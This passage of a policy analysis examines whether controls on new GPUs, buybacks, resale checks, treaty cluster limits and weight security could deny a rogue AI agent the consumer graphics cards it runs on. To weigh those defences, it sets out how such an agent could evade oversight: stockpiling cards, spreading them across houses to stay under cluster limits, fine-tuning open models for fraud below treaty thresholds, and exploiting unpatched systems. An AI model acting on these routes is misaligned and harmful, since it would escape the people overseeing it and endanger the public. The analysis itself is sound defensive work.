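Meanwhile, the best models improve faster than those trained with a fixed amount of computing power. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms raise the scores of models trained with fixed computing power by about 0.3 points a year on their scale, while the best models gain 0.55. They also relate the scale to the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. By that conversion, task length grows about threefold a year with fixed computing power and 7.6-fold for the best models.

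Over five years, the fixed model would become able to do tasks about 250 times longer. A model that can now do a ten-minute job would be able to do one that takes a person a full working week. But the frontier's lead would also grow 100-fold. The 250-fold figure is very uncertain, since the range that Ho and colleagues give for algorithmic gains would put it anywhere from 6 to 10,000. It also assumes a fixed amount of training compute, so it is only a rough guide to what a fixed card could run. Still, the same card could become far more capable while falling far behind the frontier.

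Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show mathematically when a model on a fixed budget catches up with rivals whose budgets grow exponentially. On any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing, though it can grow for years first. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap usually lasts unless scores rise extremely slowly with computing power.

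Both kinds of measure can describe the same two models. If a model makes a mistake at each step with probability ε, the longest task it can finish with probability q has about

number of steps = −ln(q) ÷ ε

A model with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, while a model with a 0.1% error rate has the same chance of finishing one with 693 steps. The second model can do tasks ten times as long, even though the two models' single-step scores, 99% and 99.9%, look nearly equal.

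A card bought today would gain less over time than the fixed budget in this theory, because the budget can buy better hardware each year. The proof still holds if only algorithms improve, as long as they keep adding to the model's effective training. But a model that has to fit in 24 GB of memory might stop improving before it reaches the ceiling.

Fogelson and colleagues point out, for example, that a cheap smartphone can now defeat the world chess champion. A better program would add almost nothing against a human opponent, but the phone still loses to a stronger program.

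Some of the harm a rogue agent could do requires only a fixed level of ability. Fogelson and colleagues give automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon as examples. Once a model that runs on one card can do such things reliably, the frontier's lead offers no direct protection, however large it is. The remaining cards therefore pose more of this kind of danger over time, as the models they can run improve. A few cards are enough, and every version of the attrition model leaves a few for well over a decade.

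Breaking into a defended network, deceiving a bank's fraud checks and hiding from investigators are more like playing against the stronger program. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that developers with the most computing power discover new capabilities first, even as older ones spread, and can use that lead to find security flaws before others exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work in biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

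The lead helps only people who use it. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox worked because existing fixes had not yet reached users. A hospital that never updates its software keeps the same defences while attackers' absolute ability grows every year. An agent running on old cards could look for such victims and avoid everyone else.

How the agent compares with its competitors also affects how much it can earn honestly. A copy on two used cards costs about 23 cents an hour to run. If newer chips let cloud companies sell the same work for 5 cents, nobody would have a reason to hire the agent, even if its model had improved since the year before. It would have to find work that cloud companies refuse, which is more likely to be criminal and to attract attention.

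The end of driver support would slowly add to these problems. NVIDIA released its last regular gaming driver for three old generations, including the GTX 1060's, in October 2025 and promised security updates until October 2028. If the RTX 3090 gets the same treatment, its regular drivers will stop around 2029 and its security updates around 2032. The cards will still work, as Engadget's *NVIDIA is ending support for its GTX 10-, 9- and 7-series GPUs* notes of the older generations, but they will be more open to attack. That would give investigators another way into a rogue agent's machines.

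### What scarcity would do to the stock

The attrition model assumes that the average life of a card is constant, but owners would treat their cards differently if prices changed. Someone who throws away a broken $150 card would probably repair one worth $3,000. If higher prices doubled the average life from four years to eight, 1.4 million high-memory cards would be left after ten years instead of 410,000.

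The price of uncontrolled cards would depend on how much the new controls bothered ordinary users. If gamers hardly noticed the controls, few people would pay extra for an old card, and owners would go on discarding old cards at the usual rate. If the controls slowed AI work or required regular approval, hobbyists and small businesses would compete for old cards. A rogue agent would then have to pay more, but owners would discard fewer cards, leaving more for it to buy. More intrusive controls could therefore keep old cards in use longer.

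High memory prices in 2026 offer a partial test. They helped cause a 9.9% fall in add-in board shipments in the third quarter, when shipments have risen by an average of 13.6% over the past ten years, according to Peddie. Gamers who put off buying a new card presumably keep using the old one. If annual sales fell to the 33.6 million forecast for 2028 and the number of cards in use stayed at 150 million, cards would eventually stay in use for about 4.5 years on average, compared with 3.3 years at the 2025 sales rate.

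TweakTown's *Latest Steam data shows GeForce RTX 50 Series growth* reported that the RTX 3060, first sold in 2021, was still the most common card on Steam in April 2026. It also reported that new 12 GB versions were about to go on sale because of demand from AI data centres. If every new card had to have a control, these would need one too, despite their old design.

The test is only partial because it concerns the price of new cards. Shipment figures don't show what used cards cost or how many people repaired theirs. The shortage also affects controlled and uncontrolled cards alike, so it can't show how much extra anyone would pay to avoid a control.

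Repairing failed cards is practical. The Titan failures came from a small part on the board, and a technician can often replace a burnt-out memory chip with one from a dead card of the same model. Retired data-centre accelerators could add to the supply, although some might be subject to firmware licensing by the time their owners sold them. One H100 has more memory than three 24 GB cards combined.

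An agent that expected a shortage could stock up early. Suppose it runs 2,000 cards for 20 years and 30% of them fail each year, the pessimistic rate that *GATE* takes from Titan. It would need 600 replacements a year, or 14,000 cards in all, including the original 2,000. At $1,000 each, they would cost $14 million. If the agent bought them before the stock began to shrink, they would make up about 3% of one year's resales. At a 4% failure rate, it would need only 3,600 cards. Some spares might corrode in storage, but an agent that could afford them would have little need to buy used cards again.

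## Measures that could reach the existing cards

Uncontrolled cards would stay useful to a rogue agent for a decade or more after controls reached every new card, and owners can refuse driver and firmware updates. A government that wanted to act sooner could buy the cards, check who trades them, limit how many anyone may run together, or try to keep dangerous models off them. The table gives rough estimates for the 5 million cards with 24 GB or more of memory, except that the higher buyback cost assumes 8 million cards.

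| Measure | Capable cards it could reach | Rough cost | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyback | A fifth to a third, if it went as well as Australia's gun buybacks | $7.5 billion to $12 billion to buy them all | Taxpayers, and owners if it is compulsory |
| Identity checks at resale | At most a tenth a year | A few million dollars a year, plus investigators | Sellers, online marketplaces, privacy groups |
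| Limit on cluster size | Only cards in groups of more than about 40 to 50 | Inspectors and space in monitored data centres | Small data centres, and governments that distrust inspectors |
| Better security for model weights | All, but only by keeping closed models off them | Borne by a few AI companies | Staff whose work it slows |
| Limits on releasing open weights | All, but only for future models | Little public money, but users lose newer models | Open-model developers and their users |

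### Buying the cards back

In a buyback, a government offers to buy qualifying cards and destroys the ones it gets. At $1,500 each, 8 million cards would cost $12 billion and 5 million would cost $7.5 billion, before testing and shipping. Many countries would have to take part, because graphics cards are easy to mail abroad.

A government buyback that paid one price for every card would bring in some models much more than others. A used RTX 3090 costs about $1,000, so its owner would have good reason to accept $1,500. An RTX 4090 costs about twice as much as a 3090, so few owners would sell one at that price. The government could pay the market price for each model, but its own purchases would push that price up. A rogue agent that needed 2,000 cards could outbid the government by $500 a card for only $1 million extra.

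A buyback would make sense only once new cards had controls. Before then, an owner could spend the $1,500 on another uncontrolled card. If any new 24 GB card cost less than that, people could also buy it just to sell it to the government.

Australia's experience with guns shows how much of a widely scattered stock a buyback can recover. After a mass shooting at Port Arthur in 1996, Australia tightly restricted semi-automatic weapons and paid owners to hand them in, collecting more than 650,000 guns in 1996 and 1997. Another buyback and several amnesties, held before and after the shooting, brought the total above a million, possibly a third of the country's guns. If so, the country had about 3 million guns, and the 1996–97 buyback recovered roughly a fifth of them.

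| Share of 5 million cards recovered | Cards left | Share of yearly resales needed for 1,000 copies | Share needed for 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 million | 0.4% | 40% |
| A fifth | 4 million | 0.5% | 50% |
| A third | 3.3 million | 0.6% | 60% |
| 96% | 200,000 | 10% | Ten years' supply |

An operation running 1,000 copies of a small model needs 2,000 cards, and a buyback as successful as Australia's would hardly affect it. The government would have to recover 96% of the stock before 2,000 cards made up a tenth of yearly resales.

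The comparison with guns understates how well a buyback can work, because the one-fifth figure is a share of all guns and the 1996 restrictions covered only some types. The programme must have recovered a larger share of the restricted types, but nobody knows how much larger, because some states had not required owners to register rifles and shotguns.

In other ways, guns were the easier case. Australian owners could no longer legally keep the restricted weapons or replace them with similar ones, and the country could police its own imports. Removing some guns can also save lives even if many remain, because some shootings happen only when a gun is within reach. A rogue agent, by contrast, would look for cards and could buy them from whoever still had them. Even so, the Australian government announced another national buyback in December 2025, after the attack at Bondi Beach, while officials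 were still building a national firearms register.

A compulsory programme would recover more cards. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) mentions this power as a way to bring AI chips into monitored data centres. It also suggests buying broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. But a government can't seize gaming cards without knowing who has them, and there is no complete list of owners.

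### Identity checks at resale

A resale rule would require dealers and online marketplaces to record each capable card's serial number and check the buyer's identity. Investigators could then look for people buying unusually many cards. If each check cost $5, checking half a million resales a year would cost $2.5 million, not counting the investigators' time.

A system that flagged anyone who bought more than three cards in a year could seriously hinder a bulk buyer. Without checks, a few people could collect 2,000 cards in six months. With the system in place, the operation would need 667 buyers to collect that many without being flagged, though it would otherwise need only about ten people to run its machines. If each buyer had a 1% chance per year of being caught or going to the police, the operation would lose about seven buyers a year, and any of them might lead investigators to the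 rest.

Small private sales would mostly escape the rule. Someone who answers a classified advertisement and pays cash leaves no record unless the seller makes one. If half of all resales happened this way, the operation could buy its 2,000 cards from less than 1% of a year's unrecorded sales. A government could ban unrecorded sales, but it would still miss most of them, and enforcing the ban would mean prosecuting people such as teenagers who sell old cards to their friends.

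The register would also fill slowly, because a card would enter it only at its first recorded sale. If 5% of cards went through a recorded sale each year, about 23% would be on the register after five years.

Scher and colleagues propose a weaker measure in a draft treaty that is otherwise very strict. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. An RTX 5090 counts as 0.42, so a sale of two would fall below that level. The draft does not require every sale to be registered, partly because Scher and colleagues expect few chips to be unaccounted for once governments have listed all the large clusters. This is plausible for H100s but not for gaming cards, most of which are in ordinary people's computers.

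### A treaty limit on clusters

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superhuman AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. The treaty would have the United States and China lead a ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>, and restrict research that makes AI more capable. Inspectors would enforce the limits by monitoring the hardware.

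Anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it in a declared facility. A cluster also exceeds the limit if it has more than 1,280 GB of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Owners of the smaller clusters above the limit might have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections to one another or are networked to work together. Gaming cards can count because the definition of an AI chip allows for repurposed hardware.

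| Card | Most cards under the computing limit | Most cards under the memory limit | Most cards under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 111 | 53 | 53 |
| RTX 4090 | 47 | 53 | 47 |
| RTX 5090 | 37 | 40 | 37 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition | 31 | 13 | 13 |

An unmonitored cluster of 53 RTX 3090s could run 26 copies of Qwen3.8-27B on two cards each, or four copies of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It could not quite hold Kimi K3.1 Pro's 1,400 GB of weights.

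That last result depends on how the treaty defines memory. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends a limit of the same size but counts only high-bandwidth memory, the fast, expensive kind used in data-centre accelerators but not in gaming cards. Under Rahman's version, someone could legally put 111 RTX 3090s in one building without monitoring, and the cards would together have enough memory for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

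A rogue agent with 2,000 RTX 3090s in a warehouse would be far over the limit. If it spread them over hundreds of houses, no single house would exceed it. The machines might still count as one cluster because they were working together, but inspectors would first have to discover that they were connected.

The draft is meant to stop large training runs, not small deployments. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the threshold for monitoring and two years to reach the threshold for a ban. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, and the thresholds are meant to exclude most household and personal use. Scher and colleagues write that controls on running models, as opposed to training them, would have to be more invasive.

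Their timetable for finding clusters reflects the same priorities.

| Size of cluster in H100-equivalents | When authorities would have registered it |
|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Day 10 |
| 100 | Day 100 |
| 16 | Year 2 |
| 1 | Never |

They also assess 11 ways of finding chips, from sales records to sting operations, and mark none as useful for finding a holding of one H100-equivalent. Two RTX 4090s running one copy of a small model are an even smaller holding.

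The treaty could affect old cards more by limiting the models that people can run on them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. If that continued, the cluster limit would have to fall just as fast to give the same protection. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 0.6 after three years, which is less than two RTX 5090s. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say that doing so would not be "morally desirable" anyway. They would restrict research partly to avoid the need for such monitoring.

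The draft would also stop retired data-centre accelerators from reaching the used market. Chips from monitored clusters would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, and salvaging parts would require permission. None of this is likely soon because, as the authors acknowledge, the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### Tracking down older hardware

Several other proposals for checking compliance with AI rules also rely on finding chips already in use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests a census of older data-centre chips based on manufacturers' records, followed by a register and inspections. Aarne and Petrie think the census could find nearly all of these chips, because a fairly small number of multinational companies own most of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation,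 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a register, records of each change of owner and random audits, but only for state-of-the-art chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because many smaller sites could train a model together. Tracking works best when there are few sellers and large orders, but gaming cards are sold through thousands of shops, usually one at a time.

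Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer GPUs. They expect intelligence agencies and inspectors to notice any government or large company that used these cards on a large scale. Smaller groups could still get some, but without the weights of a powerful model they would be unlikely to pose a major threat. If small amounts of hardware did prove dangerous, recalling the gaming cards already sold would be impractical, so controls on new cards would do little to hamper malicious users. Police and intelligence agencies would have to deal with those users anyway.

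The point about recalls is strong, and the slow decline in the stock of existing cards supports it. The assumption about weights is much weaker, because anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the best closed models, and an escaped model would already have its own weights.

Current proposals would struggle to prevent a developer from secretly training a large model across many small sites. Rahman compares ways to catch such a developer. The ratings below are for developers not backed by a government.

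| Measure | Effectiveness | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Low |
| Whistleblower programme | High | Very low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Low |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Medium |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Extreme |

The top rating does not apply to gaming cards, which can't do reliable location checks. Rahman warns that even many AI chips already in use would escape such controls for the rest of their working lives.

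Whistleblower programmes are more promising because they work with any hardware. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects as a result of their tips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. With a rogue agent, there might be no company to fine, so the government would have to fund the reward. Hardware for 1,000 copies of the agent would cost $2.75 million, and a reward of 10–30% of that would be $275,000 to $825,000. That might tempt an accomplice, but not someone who believed the client was an ordinary small business.

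Electricity use is a weaker clue, which Scher and colleagues consider useful only for clusters of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. A sensor on the machine itself can reveal much more. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's electric current and trained a detector to recognize permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained banned training, including training that Kimpson had disguised. But someone has to find the machine before attaching a sensor, and the detector treats running a model as permitted work, which is mostly what a rogue agent would be doing.

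Monitoring network traffic would help even less, because most of it is encrypted and an agent whose model fits on one machine needs to send only ordinary messages and web requests.

### Keeping closed models off the cards

A rogue agent needs both hardware and a model. If nobody can keep old cards away from such an agent, it becomes more important to keep the most capable models from escaping. One stolen copy of the weights could run on any set of cards with enough memory, and the model's developer could not switch it off.

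AI companies can protect weights by limiting who can reach them, keeping them on separate machines and restricting how much data leaves the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping the weights inside a secure data centre and closely monitoring activity there. The largest models are easier to protect because their weights take longer to copy. A 1,400 GB file would take about three hours to copy at one gigabit a second, but 13 days at 10 megabits a second. A slower outgoing connection could give staff time to notice the copying, and answers to users take up very little data by comparison.

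AI companies protected their model weights poorly when Belfield reviewed their security in September 2024. None had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies may have improved since then, but the threats have also changed. An AI agent that does a company's research may need access to the same systems as employees, so a company trying to prevent the agent from escaping has to treat it as a possible insider threat.

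Better security would cost a few companies money and slow some of their work, but it would require nothing of people who own graphics cards. It would also protect the companies from ordinary theft, so they have a commercial reason to pay for at least part of it. But it would not help against an agent that someone built from an open-weight model.

### Limiting the release of open weights

Governments could require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing its weights. They could ban the release of a model that was too capable, or delay it while defenders used the model to find and fix security flaws. A limit based only on size would miss the small models that matter most here, so the tests would have to measure what a model could do as an agent.

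Limiting model releases could affect every existing card at once. If developers stopped releasing better models that run on a single card, agents that depend on such models would be stuck with today's versions, apart from any gains from fine-tuning or better software. Defenders could still move to newer closed models.

One country could not limit access to open models on its own. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese, so a limit only in the United States would leave it and its successors available. If only China stopped new releases and withdrew Kimi K3.1 Pro from official download sites, people who already had copies could still share them.

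For the same reason, nobody can recall models that developers have already released. Qwen3.8-27B fits on a cheap memory stick. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using the open models they have, but would ban further training of existing models above 10<sup>23</sup> operations and require approval for anything above 10<sup>22</sup>. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes only about 1.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, less than one six-thousandth of the level that requires approval. A rogue agent could therefore adapt an old model to a particular fraud without coming near either limit.

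Release limits are more useful the earlier they start, because each new open model permanently raises the level of capability available to a rogue agent. They would also harm people who rely on open models. Doctors and lawyers can run these models on their own machines without sending confidential files to another company. Researchers need the weights to study how models work, and small companies adapt them for specialised jobs. Some governments also prefer models that a foreign company can't withdraw. These users could keep the models they have, but they would fall further behind people willing to use closed services.

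### The cost to lawful owners

Roughly 180 to 250 million discrete GPUs are in use, nearly all of them for games or ordinary work. Even among the 5 million capable cards, an operation with 2,000 would hold only 0.04%. A rule covering all these cards would therefore apply almost entirely to people who had done nothing wrong.

This also makes suspicious purchases hard to judge. If a resale check wrongly flagged 1% of half a million yearly sales, investigators would have 5,000 false leads a year. Some of the flagged buyers would be building computers for a school or a small film studio. The register would also be a risk, because burglars could use a leaked copy to find homes with expensive graphics cards.

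Monitoring what people do with their cards would be far more intrusive. A rogue agent and a hobbyist can run the same model, so a regulator would often have to see the model's inputs and outputs to tell them apart. These could include medical questions, unpublished work or private messages. Baker and colleagues warn that even verification aimed at large AI projects could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They limit their proposals to very large projects partly to avoid intruding on smaller ones.

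A compulsory buyback would need less surveillance once officials knew who owned the cards, but compensation at market price would cover only the hardware, not the work owners could no longer do with it. If the only legal replacement needed a licence, people who edited films or ran private AI models at home would also need permission to continue.

A buyback on the Australian scale would give the public little protection against a small operation for its cost, raising the operation's share of yearly resales from 0.4% to about 0.6% at most. Checks on bulk purchases offer more protection against a large operation, and they could be much less intrusive than a full register. Online marketplaces already know how many cards each account buys. A rule could make them report only accounts that bought, say, more than 20 capable cards in a year, so someone who bought one for a home computer would not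 appear in any government file.
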